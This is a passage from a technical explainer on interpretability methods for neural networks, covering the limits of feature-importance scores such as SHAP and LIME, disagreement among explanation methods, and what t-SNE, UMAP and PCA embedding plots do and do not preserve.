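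The second is a test on trained networks. For each of five tabular and three image datasets, the researchers trained ten networks and explained their predictions for 20 examples. To find the true effect of a feature, they ran the network on 20 copies of the example, varying that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked if the scores predicted both whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

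SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

Part of SHAP's failure on the first task may come from how the researchers read the scores. They took a larger positive score as evidence that raising the feature would help. As the example of f at 0.25 shows, that rule fails for about half of all inputs even when the model is a straight line. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline set every feature to its minimum instead of zero (the average in the tabular data). This fits the explanation, because no feature can lie below its minimum. The test is good evidence against a common way of reading scores, but weaker evidence that the scores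 contain no useful information. The image results are also little evidence about larger parts of a picture, since each test changed a single pixel.

The theorems therefore show that a reader needs other evidence about the model before drawing conclusions from a score, not that a particular score is misleading. Knowing that the model is a shallow tree or a smooth function can provide that evidence, but it is unclear how smooth the function must be. Günther and colleagues' 2025 definition establishes only whether an explanation provides information, not how much. They note that image classifiers can be accurate and have low curvature, but the set of low-curvature functions is still quite complex.

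### Explanations that hold over a region

The provider can guarantee how the explanation behaves near the input instead of assuming that the whole model is simple. In the 2025 paper, a locally stable gradient explanation includes a radius r and a number δ. The gradients at any two points within r of the input differ by at most δ times the distance between the points. With this guarantee, the gradient is informative even if the model is known only to be differentiable with a limited slope.

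The 2026 paper extends the idea to SHAP. The provider states a region of inputs and a tolerance εⱼ for each feature, and guarantees that within that region no feature's SHAP value changes by more than its tolerance. Because the SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the prediction, the model's output cannot change by more than the sum of the tolerances. The explanation is informative if real inputs can fall within the region and the tolerances are small enough.

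But an informative explanation may still not answer the reader's question. Suppose a provider guarantees that the Shapley value stays between 0.20 and 0.30 for all x from 0.70 to 0.80. This is informative because it limits the output to between 0.70 and 0.80 over that range. Yet f, g and h all satisfy the guarantee, so the reader cannot tell from it whether raising x would help.

Plotting the Shapley values at many inputs would distinguish these three models, because with only one feature the plot has the same shape as the model. With several features, the plot can mislead. The 2026 paper describes a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease and plots the SHAP values for age across similar patients. In one example, the values rise with age, but raising a particular patient's age while keeping everything else the same lowers the predicted risk. This can happen because the plot shows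 only the SHAP value for age. Changing age can also change the values for other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and these changes may outweigh the change in age's own value.

To warn readers about such cases, Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which come with an explanation and give instructions for interpreting it. For the heart disease model, the provider takes the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient, changes only their ages and records how much each prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest change as dotted lines around the plot. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. The lines come from testing the model directly on the altered patients, not from SHAP.

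A card can also state the limits of recourse. In an example from the 2026 paper, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank, and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would get her one. She saves $5,000 a year for two years, but she is then 34, and the advice may no longer apply if the model uses age. It might also fail if she saves more than the suggested amount. A card for a decision tree trained on German credit data addresses both problems. According to the card, having more than 100 Deutschmarks in savings will be enough as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but changes in their job or number of dependants could alter the decision.

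These guarantees have to come from someone with good access to the model. Outsiders could collect many decisions with their explanations and check them for consistency. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this requires.

### Testing the change directly

Someone who can run the model can often answer the question without an importance score. One extra run at x = 0.80 distinguishes f, g and h. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, finding the true effects took 20 runs per feature, or 200 for an example with ten features. Their SHAP estimates used up to 500 sets of features, with 100 baseline examples for each set, which can mean 50,000 runs, and were still about as accurate as guessing.

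Showing that a model ignores a feature takes more runs than finding one change that matters, but a few runs may be enough if the model's output cannot change too quickly. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and the aim is to detect an output change of at least 0.01 as the feature increases by up to 0.05. If there is such a change, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. Eleven values chosen at random from the range then have at least a 91% chance of revealing a difference, since 1 − 0.8¹¹ is 0.914.

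The number of runs grows quickly when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a similar change across ten features with over 90% probability takes about 20,000 runs. Direct tests also show only what the model would do with the altered input. If earning more would also change an applicant's savings or job, the test has to include those changes.

### When methods give different reasons

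Calling the top-ranked feature "the reason for the decision" assumes that other reasonable methods would also rank it first. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

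The data scientists paid little attention to differences in the size of the scores, since 24 of them thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They were more concerned about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy had counted towards refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another. This data scientist would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

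The researchers derived six measures of agreement from these interviews, four of which compare the top k features. For example, one method's top three might be income (+), debt (−) and address (+), and another's might be income (−), address (+) and age (−).

| Measure | What must match | Agreement in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Feature in both lists | 2/3 (income, address) |
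| Rank agreement | Feature and position | 1/3 (income) |
| Sign agreement | Feature and sign | 1/3 (address) |
| Signed rank agreement | Feature, position and sign | 0 |

The other two compare how the two methods order any chosen set of features. Rank correlation compares the complete orders, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

The researchers used these measures to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news text and photos, and the results varied widely. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but it compared the top five of only seven features. Two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average, and always at least 60%.

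The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and even more on text. For the 11 most important words in news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photos, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches of the image, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The size of the features can therefore affect agreement as much as the type of data does.

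To find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, the researchers showed pairs of explanations to 25 participants from universities and companies. In 68% of responses, participants thought that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had selected pairs with various levels of agreement, so this figure does not estimate how often methods disagree in practice. In 86% of responses, participants either resolved the conflict with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. When Kernel SHAP was part of a conflict, participants chose it 66.7% of the time, the highest rate of any method.

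Importance methods can give different scores without any of them being wrong. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and several gradient methods, all approximate the model with a simpler function near the input. They differ in what counts as "near" and in how they measure the approximation error. The right method therefore depends on the question, and a researcher's favourite method may not suit it.

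More recent studies have found similar conflicts. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, the overall rankings from SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. But only 20 of the 28 pairs among those eight were in the same order in both rankings, a level of agreement not statistically distinguishable from chance. LIME's most important feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP.

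Even a single method can explain the same prediction differently each time it is run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares five runs of Kernel SHAP on each prediction of a neural network for tabular data. On two datasets, the feature with the highest average importance came first in about 96% to 97% of runs. On a third dataset, about credit, it did so in only 70.2% of runs, or 80.3% with a better way of choosing the baseline examples. Exact calculation would remove this variation, but not the disagreements between methods.

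Retraining the model also changes the importance scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared the SHAP rankings of closely correlated measurements across 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset. Depending on the pair of measurements, their order differed between two models in 28% to 48% of comparisons. Random ordering would give 50%. A ranking from one model may describe that model correctly, but it is poor evidence about which measurement matters in the disease.

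When several explanations are available, whoever provides them can choose the most convenient one. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) reports high levels of disagreement among methods that suggest what a person should change to get a different decision. A malicious provider could exploit this to mention or leave out particular features.

Agreement between explanation methods is not enough to show that a conclusion is right. With the same baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both find that x contributes +0.25 to the predictions of f and of a continuous version of g, but neither shows that raising x would have opposite effects on the two predictions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more closely, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This could be useful if it produces simpler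 models.

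## Embedding plots: how they are made and what they preserve

To make an embedding plot, a program turns each input's embedding into a point on the page, which always loses some of the relationships between embeddings. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold 1,001 points that are all the same distance from one another, but a plane can hold only three. Each plotting method loses different relationships, so a viewer has to know how the program made the plot.

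Much of the evidence comes from biology, where researchers use the same methods to plot cells by the activity of thousands of genes. The methods treat both kinds of data as lists of numbers.

### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and uses each point's positions along these two directions as its coordinates. No other linear mapping to the same number of dimensions keeps more of the variance (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*).

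The two-unit loan network gives its four kinds of applicant the embeddings (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Projecting these onto a line with PCA places them at 0, 0, 0.79 and 1.40. This keeps 79% of the variance but reduces two distances that were both 1 to 0.79 and 0.62. PCA can shrink distances but never lengthens them. Two points that are far apart in a PCA plot are therefore at least as far apart in the original data, but two that are close may differ in a direction the plot leaves out.

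This shrinking becomes a problem when there are many clusters. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) generated 5,000 points in ten well-separated clusters, each equally far from all the others. The clusters overlapped heavily in the PCA plot because a plane has no room for ten equidistant clusters of that size.

### t-SNE

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced a method that tries to preserve each point's neighbours instead of all the distances. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) first turns distances into probabilities. The probability that point i would pick j as its neighbour is

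p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two embeddings and the sum covers every point except i. The width σᵢ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance, and it differs from point to point. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, ρ, and the program adjusts each σᵢ until the entropy of that point's probabilities is log₂ρ. An even choice among 30 points has an entropy of log₂30, so a perplexity of 30 gives each point roughly 30 effective neighbours, however far away they are. The program then combines the two directions into one number for each pair,

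pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n,

where n is the number of points.

The points on the page, y, have similarities of their own, with a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

where the sum covers all pairs. This formula has a heavy tail, which means that it falls slowly with distance. For the similarity to drop to 1% of its maximum, two points must be almost 10 units apart. With exp(−d²), about 2.1 units would be enough. Points that are moderately far apart in the data can therefore move much farther apart on the page, which relieves the crowding seen in PCA.

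t-SNE looks for the layout that minimises the KL divergence between the two sets of similarities, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). Placing true neighbours far apart makes pᵢⱼ much larger than qᵢⱼ and costs a lot. Placing unrelated points together costs much less. The program starts from an initial layout and improves it by gradient descent, moving each point i in the direction

Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yⱼ − yᵢ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²).

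Point j attracts point i if the two are less similar in the plot than in the data, and repels it if they are more similar. The algorithm strengthens the attraction at first so that groups can form. It stops when the forces balance, usually at a local optimum, so a different starting layout can give a different plot.

### UMAP

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) also works by attraction and repulsion, but it starts by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours. The strength of a link is

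exp(−(dᵢⱼ − dᵢ) / σᵢ),

where dᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour thus always gets a strength of 1. The program chooses σᵢ so that the strengths of the k links add up to log₂k, and then merges the links in the two directions.

UMAP makes the layout by repeatedly picking a link, favouring stronger ones, and pulling its two points together. After each pull, it pushes one of the two away from a few points chosen at random. *On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) showed that this sampling changes what UMAP optimises. In the published objective, nearly every unlinked pair should repel with a weight of 1. The actual weight is about m log₂k / n, where m is the number of random pushes per pull, k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of points. With five pushes, 15 neighbours and 10,000 points, the weight is about 0.002.

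The excess attraction can produce shapes that are not in the data. Damrich and Hamprecht gave UMAP 1,000 points from a flat ring, which needed no reduction, and used the ring itself as the starting layout. UMAP still squeezed the ring's band almost to a line. In data from a worm, it also drew one type of cell as a thin thread, although a PCA plot showed those cells spreading in two directions. When the researchers inverted the strengths of the links, so that weak ones became strong, the plot stayed much the same. UMAP therefore seems to depend mainly on which points are linked, and very little on how strong the links are.

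### Measuring how well a plot keeps neighbours

The simplest measure is neighbour recall, the share of a point's k nearest neighbours that are the same in the plot and in the original data. Trustworthiness also takes into account how wrong the false neighbours are:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k).

For each point i, the inner sum covers the points j that are among its k nearest in the plot but not in the data, and r(i, j) is j's rank by original distance from i. If k is 10, a false neighbour that is really the 11th nearest adds 1 to the sum, and the 1,011th nearest adds 1,001. Trustworthiness therefore falls when the plot lays one cluster on top of another. Continuity uses the same formula with plot and data exchanged, so it falls when the plot separates true neighbours, for example by splitting a cluster in two.

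In a large dataset, trustworthiness can be high even when a plot makes many small errors. Suppose a plot of 10,000 points gets all ten nearest neighbours of every point wrong, but the false neighbours rank 30th on average in the original data. Recall is zero, yet trustworthiness is 0.998. A random layout would score about 0.5.

### Which points are neighbours

In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in t-SNE and UMAP plots with its 30 nearest by gene activity. On datasets from mouse brains, embryos and cell cultures, the average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than about 14 shared cells. Biologists usually reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA before they run t-SNE or UMAP. Even when the plots were compared with the PCA-reduced data,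 the average distance was above 0.8, which corresponds to fewer than about ten shared cells.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) show in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that some loss is unavoidable. Their requirement is weak: neighbours must be less than some distance r apart on the plot, and all other pairs at least αr apart. Suppose α is 1 and one point has many neighbours that are not neighbours of one another. These neighbours must all lie within r of the central point but at least r from each other. Any two of them are then more than 60° apart as seen from the centre, so a two-dimensional plot has room for only five. Each extra dimension multiplies the available room, so the number of dimensions has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of neighbours.

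Most possible patterns of neighbours are similarly hard to plot in few dimensions. Any two points are only a few links apart, so the whole plot must fit in a small space, but points can share a spot only if they are all neighbours of one another, and such groups are small. Snoeck and colleagues prove that for an overwhelming majority of patterns, the number of dimensions any method needs grows with log n. This generally holds even when the points form clear clusters, and a slightly weaker version holds when every point has the same small number of neighbours.

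How much this matters for an ordinary dataset depends on α. When α is 1, a Euclidean plot of 10,000 points would need hundreds of dimensions for most patterns. When α is 0.5, so that some unrelated points may lie closer than some neighbours, the explicit bound rules out a flat plot only above about 67 million points. "Most patterns" here means most of all conceivable patterns, and real data are much more regular. The theorem shows that no future method can keep neighbours exactly in general, but Chari and Pachter's measurements are better evidence of how much current plots lose.

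The false neighbours are often similar points, though. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reanalysed three of Chari and Pachter's datasets with ten neighbours per cell. Recall was between 15% and 40% for t-SNE and UMAP, yet the neighbours in the plot predicted a cell's type correctly more than 90% of the time. A viewer can therefore reasonably conclude that a point resembles the group around it, but not that the closest point on the page is its closest match.

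### Whether there are clusters

Arora and colleagues (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that if the data contain round, sufficiently well-separated clusters, t-SNE's gradient descent produces a plot with matching separate clusters. They did not prove the converse, that separate clusters in a plot match clusters in the data. Real clusters also do not always meet the conditions of the proofs, and Yang and colleagues (2021) found well-clustered datasets whose clusters t-SNE did not show even after reasonable tuning.

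A viewer, however, starts from the plot and wants to know about the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that the plot does not reveal how strong the clusters are. Suppose we add the same constant c to every squared distance. Each term in the formula for p(j|i) becomes

exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + c) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−c / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²).

The first factor is the same for every j, so it cancels from the fraction. This leaves the probabilities unchanged for any σᵢ, so a given perplexity yields the same σᵢ as before. The objective is therefore the same, and so are the layouts to which t-SNE can converge.

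For example, suppose two large clusters have a squared distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 4 between points in different ones, and c is 100. A point's silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 mean clear separation, and values near 0 mean almost none.

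| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 4 | 104 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 2 | 10.20 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.015 |

In the original data, points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same cluster. In the altered data, they are only about 1.5% farther apart than points in the same cluster, but t-SNE produces the same plot.

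Such data can exist. One way to construct them is to give every point an extra coordinate of its own, equal to √50 for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of these coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with a positive silhouette score, and for any smaller positive score, there is an "impostor" dataset with that smaller score and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. They built an impostor for a well-known set of 2,638 cells. Its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's, although its clusters were far weaker. The UMAP plots of the two datasets also looked much alike, except that some clusters changed position.

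The impostor still has clusters, because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the order of each point's neighbours unchanged. The extra coordinates behave like random noise that differs for each point, which in many dimensions adds about the same amount to every squared distance. Ignoring this noise may help a viewer see real groups. But if the extra differences are meaningful, the plot greatly overstates how distinct the groups are.

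The same cancellation makes t-SNE unstable. Multiplying all distances by a constant has no effect either, because σᵢ changes in proportion. We can therefore make all the distances in any dataset almost equal, without changing its plot, by adding a large constant and then rescaling. This can make two datasets nearly identical even though their plots are completely different. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 equidistant points. Changing the squared distances by at most 1% led to strikingly different plots, some with clear clusters. These changes were deliberate, so they don't show how often accidental ones have the same effect. But distances in high-dimensional data tend to be similar, and t-SNE is most sensitive when they are.

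Adding one point can hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE displayed the groups correctly. They then added a point at the overall average. In so many dimensions, the squared distance from a point to the average is only about half the squared distance between two points, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most others. t-SNE pulled them all towards it, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. The PCA plot hardly changed. In a test on 2,225 news articles, represented by 1,024-number embeddings from a language model, adding 220 points between topics could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot.

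Ordinary settings can also change the clusters a plot shows. According to *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (2019), the number of clusters in a t-SNE plot can depend strongly on the perplexity. Coda and colleagues warn that weakly clustered data can produce false clusters if the early phase of strong attraction lasts too long. Adding new points to an existing map can also create false structure. When Chari and Pachter placed evenly distributed random points on a UMAP plot of real cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells.

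People often colour a plot by the groups that a clustering program found and take the match between the colours and the layout as confirmation. Chari and Pachter point out that common software passes the same nearest-neighbour graph to both the clustering and plotting programs. The groups and the plot are then likely to agree even if the graph represents the data badly.

### How far apart and how dense

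The gaps between clusters are poor evidence of how different they are. In the data with ten equidistant clusters, t-SNE placed some in the middle and the rest in a ring around them, so clusters on opposite sides of the ring appeared much less alike than adjacent ones. Coda and colleagues consider the relative positions of clusters meaningless when the starting layout is random. Starting from a PCA layout may help.

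Chari and Pachter tested this on real data by ranking cell types by their average distance from one another. The rankings from the plots correlated at 0.4 or less with those from the original data. They also selected groups of three to eight cells that were all about equally far apart, some groups tightly packed and others widely spread. The UMAP plot scattered both kinds of group in the same way. Across two datasets, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group rose 4- to 200-fold.

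The size of a cluster on the page is also a poor guide to its density. If we shrink a well-separated cluster in the original data to a tenth of its width, t-SNE shrinks σᵢ for its points by the same factor, so their probabilities and the picture hardly change. UMAP adjusts its scale to each point similarly. Damrich and Hamprecht cite a finding that UMAP spreads out dense regions and contracts sparse ones, which is the opposite of what a viewer would assume. Comparing densities between two groups of cells is unreliable too. Chari and Pachter found populations that appeared in only one group when UMAP used one number of neighbours, but in both when it used another.

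### Outliers

t-SNE is likely to hide an input that the network represents very differently from all the others, even though that input may be the most interesting one in the dataset. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the width of the empty gap between it and the remaining points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that this ratio cannot be much above 3.3 in a large t-SNE plot, even if it is a million in the data.

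Every point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, however distant its neighbours are, so the values of pᵢⱼ for an outlier total at least 1/(2n). If the outlier were very far away in the plot, its values of qᵢⱼ would total less than that, and the attraction would pull it back. In practice, the ratio was seldom above 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points.

For example, the researchers plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, of which 50 were fraudulent and very different from the rest. PCA kept most of the frauds apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary records. UMAP tends to put outliers even deeper inside clusters. PCA is the better choice for finding outliers, but Chari and Pachter note that a two-dimensional PCA plot of equidistant points can show outliers and structure that do not exist.

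### Are the plots useful for exploration?

Chari and Pachter conclude that t-SNE and UMAP plots are "counter-productive" for exploring biological data. To show how arbitrary the shapes are, they wrote a program called Picasso that arranges cells in the outline of an elephant while trying to preserve distances. They found that the elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and sometimes better.

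Lause and colleagues reproduced this result but objected that both measures assess distances, which t-SNE and UMAP were not designed to preserve. The elephant embedding did far worse than t-SNE and UMAP on measures of how well neighbours and cell types are preserved.

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Flat PCA and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the plot are of the same cell type | above 90% | below 62% |
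| Neighbours in the plot are also neighbours in the data | above 15% | below 5% |

This is a good answer to the claim that the plots are no better than one shaped like an elephant. The cell types in these datasets came from clustering, which could have favoured methods that display clusters, but the researchers got the same result with simulated cells of known type. The result doesn't show that gaps, densities or outliers in the plots are reliable, and Lause and colleagues agree that the plots distort distances and are unsuitable for further calculations.

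They also found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. They think this suggests that distances in high-dimensional data are a poor standard, because noise obscures the real groups. But the scores would also rise if the plots exaggerated weak clusters, as Bergam and colleagues later proved t-SNE can. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The simulation supports the first explanation for data of that kind, since the groups were real, but for a new dataset nobody knows in advance how much of the distance is noise.

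de Bodt and colleagues defend the plots as a source of hypotheses, to be tested by other means. They report that plots have helped them notice duplicated samples, wrong labels and an unexpected cluster of retracted papers. Chari and Pachter reply in advance that a user who doesn't know which properties a plot preserves is exploring the method and the data at the same time, and may adjust the settings until the picture matches expectations. Their objection is strongest when nobody checks the result. An apparent group of duplicates is easy to confirm by comparing the original records, whereas an apparent gap between two clusters needs a measurement in the full set of dimensions, such as the silhouette score.

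## Embedding plots as explanations of predictions

*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) includes a well-known embedding plot from a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. The researchers ran 932 test photographs through the network, recorded the 2,048 activations of its last hidden layer for each one, and plotted these activations with t-SNE. When they coloured the points by four broad disease classes, lesions of the same class mostly lay together.

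When the classes form separate islands in a plot like this, the separation is weaker evidence that the network has learned the classes than it looks, and it reveals almost nothing about why the network decided as it did. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that people commonly examine how well a plot separates the classes when they want to explain a trained model. The simple argument for doing so is that separate islands show that the network has learned the classes, and that the plot therefore explains the network's decisions.

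### Separate islands mostly restate accuracy

The output layer of a typical classifier computes one score for each class,

sₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ,

where h is the embedding from the last hidden layer, wₖ is the list of weights for class k and bₖ is a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score, so it prefers class 1 to class 2 exactly when

(w₁ − w₂)·h + b₁ − b₂ > 0.

This condition divides the space of embeddings along a flat boundary. Training lowers the error by moving the two classes to opposite sides of the boundary, then usually moves them farther from it. If a network is accurate, most of its embeddings must be on the correct sides, so a plot that shows the classes apart gives little information beyond the network's accuracy.

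Clusters of training examples in an embedding plot don't show that the network has learned anything general. A large enough network can memorise randomly assigned labels, and its last layer then separates the training examples by those labels. Clusters of test examples, like the ones Esteva and colleagues used, are better evidence.

Clusters can also appear without any classifier. When van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE, they plotted MNIST digits from the pixel values alone, and the ten digits separated almost completely. Crediting a network with the clusters in its plot therefore requires comparing that plot with one of the raw inputs. In interviews for *Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) with nine people who work with embeddings, one noted that a poorly clustered plot doesn't necessarily mean a bad model.

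### A position is not a reason

Colour makes the plots more persuasive than they should be. Suppose someone plots the embeddings of the two-unit loan network and colours them by steady income. The colours match the layout perfectly, because only the applicants without a steady income are at (0, 0). Colouring by time at the address gives the same picture, although the scorer never reads that feature. Any property that correlates with the classes will seem to explain the layout.

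An embedding plot may show little without colours. Some experts interviewed for *Emblaze* described plots of unlabelled data as a "blob of points". Another found t-SNE useful mainly when the network had already learned what they wanted it to, because "you've already interpreted it before".

The plot also doesn't show which feature or rule the network uses. If the stand-in that uses C instead of A replaced the loan network's hidden layer, the plot for real applicants would be identical, even though the network would now rely on address instead of income.

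Nearness to known cases is more informative. If a new photograph lies among confirmed melanomas, a doctor can look for what they have in common with it, which may suggest a reason for the prediction. But the property that places them close together in the plot may have no effect on the model's output.

Suppose the loan network has a third hidden unit, which is 10 for applicants at the lender's northern branch and 0 for those at the southern branch. The output layer gives this unit a weight of zero, so the branch doesn't affect any score. If the branches are equally busy and serve the same mix of applicants, the branch accounts for 98% of the variance in the embeddings, and a PCA plot shows two clusters 10 units apart, one for each branch. Approved and refused applicants at the same branch are at most 1.4 units apart. The scores can therefore depend on differences too small to notice in the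 plot and be unaffected by the directions that dominate it.

### What the plots have revealed

Embedding plots have been more successful at suggesting what to investigate. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that learned to play Atari games from screen images. The researchers made a t-SNE plot of its last hidden layer during two hours of Space Invaders and coloured each point by the reward the network predicted. Some screens that looked different lay close together. Mnih and colleagues attributed this to the bunkers that shield the player, which matter little near the end of a level. This explanation is plausible, but the plot alone can't confirm it. A direct test would be to erase the bunkers from a screen and check whether the predicted reward changes.

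Plots can also reveal subgroups that the network had no labels for. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a network to distinguish real changes in the night sky, such as supernovae, from false detections. The network had only these two classes, but a UMAP plot of its last hidden layer showed different kinds of false detection in different regions. One region contained images with negative residues from subtracting an earlier picture of the sky, and another contained images with the paired bright and dark spots that appear when two pictures are misaligned.

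The same plot helped the researchers look for wrong labels. Their training data labelled every detection from the actual survey as false, though some were certainly real, so a detection labelled false that appears among the real ones is worth rechecking. Most errors lay where the two classes met. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues treat the plot as a qualitative complement to their measurements. They note that they assembled its example images by hand, so the images only approximately match the regions they illustrate.

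In a study of radio receivers, UMAP was helpful in one analysis and probably misleading in another. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) examined a network that recovers transmitted bits from a noisy signal. They expected its activations to form groups that correspond to distinct concepts, but a two-dimensional UMAP plot of an early layer's activations showed a continuous band ordered by the signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the signal relative to the noise). This fits the way conventional receivers adapt gradually to noise.

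The researchers then tried clustering the activations of the network's final block, both with and without UMAP.

| Clustering of the final block | Signals in clusters | Clusters | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After UMAP to five dimensions | about 24,000 | 1,176 | no clear physical meaning |
| Without UMAP | about 19,000 | 139 | clearer, with groups at low and high signal-to-noise ratios |

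UMAP produced more compact groups and placed more signals in them, so its plot would have looked like an improvement. Tuononen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that UMAP split a continuous structure. The 139 clusters are not a correct answer for judging the others, but the number of groups clearly depended on the processing.

A plot can also show the network's components instead of its inputs. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), each point represents one neuron. The method collects the image patches that activate the neuron most strongly and passes them to a separate model, CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. It averages the resulting vectors to get the neuron's position in that space, and UMAP reduces these positions to two dimensions.

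The map of a network that detects melanoma contained neurons for valid signs, such as a blue-white veil, but also for rulers, sticking plasters and reddened skin. Relevance scores, which divide a prediction among the neurons that contributed to it, showed that plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and that rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma than against it.

Earlier work had already reported these misleading cues, so Dreyer and colleagues included them in the list of concepts to search for. The search compared vectors in CLIP's full space and the map displayed the results, so the map alone did not reveal the cues. Nearby neurons on such a map are similar in CLIP's space, but not necessarily in the network under study. The researchers point out that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish may be close in meaning but have different functions in a network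 that has to distinguish the two animals.

The method found unexpected cues in a network that classifies everyday images. Some neurons that contributed to the label "ox" matched none of the listed concepts, so the researchers inspected them by hand and linked them to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. To test some of these cues, they generated images without an ox. Images with only a person, a palm tree or a cart did not get "ox" scores similar to those of real ox images. When an image contained all three, "ox" was among the network's top five labels more than half of the time.

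### Drawing the decision boundary into the plot

An ordinary embedding plot shows where inputs lie but not where the network's decision changes. For the two-unit loan network we can add this exactly, because its embeddings already have two dimensions. The score reaches the approval threshold of 0.5 along the line

0.3h₁ + 0.5h₂ = 0.4.

The approved applicant at (1, 1) is 0.69 units from this line, and the refused applicant at (1, 0) is 0.17 units away. The line therefore shows that the refusal is much closer to changing than the approval, which the points alone do not show.

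For larger networks, Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, developed a method that draws an approximate boundary. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024), which builds on it, describes four steps:

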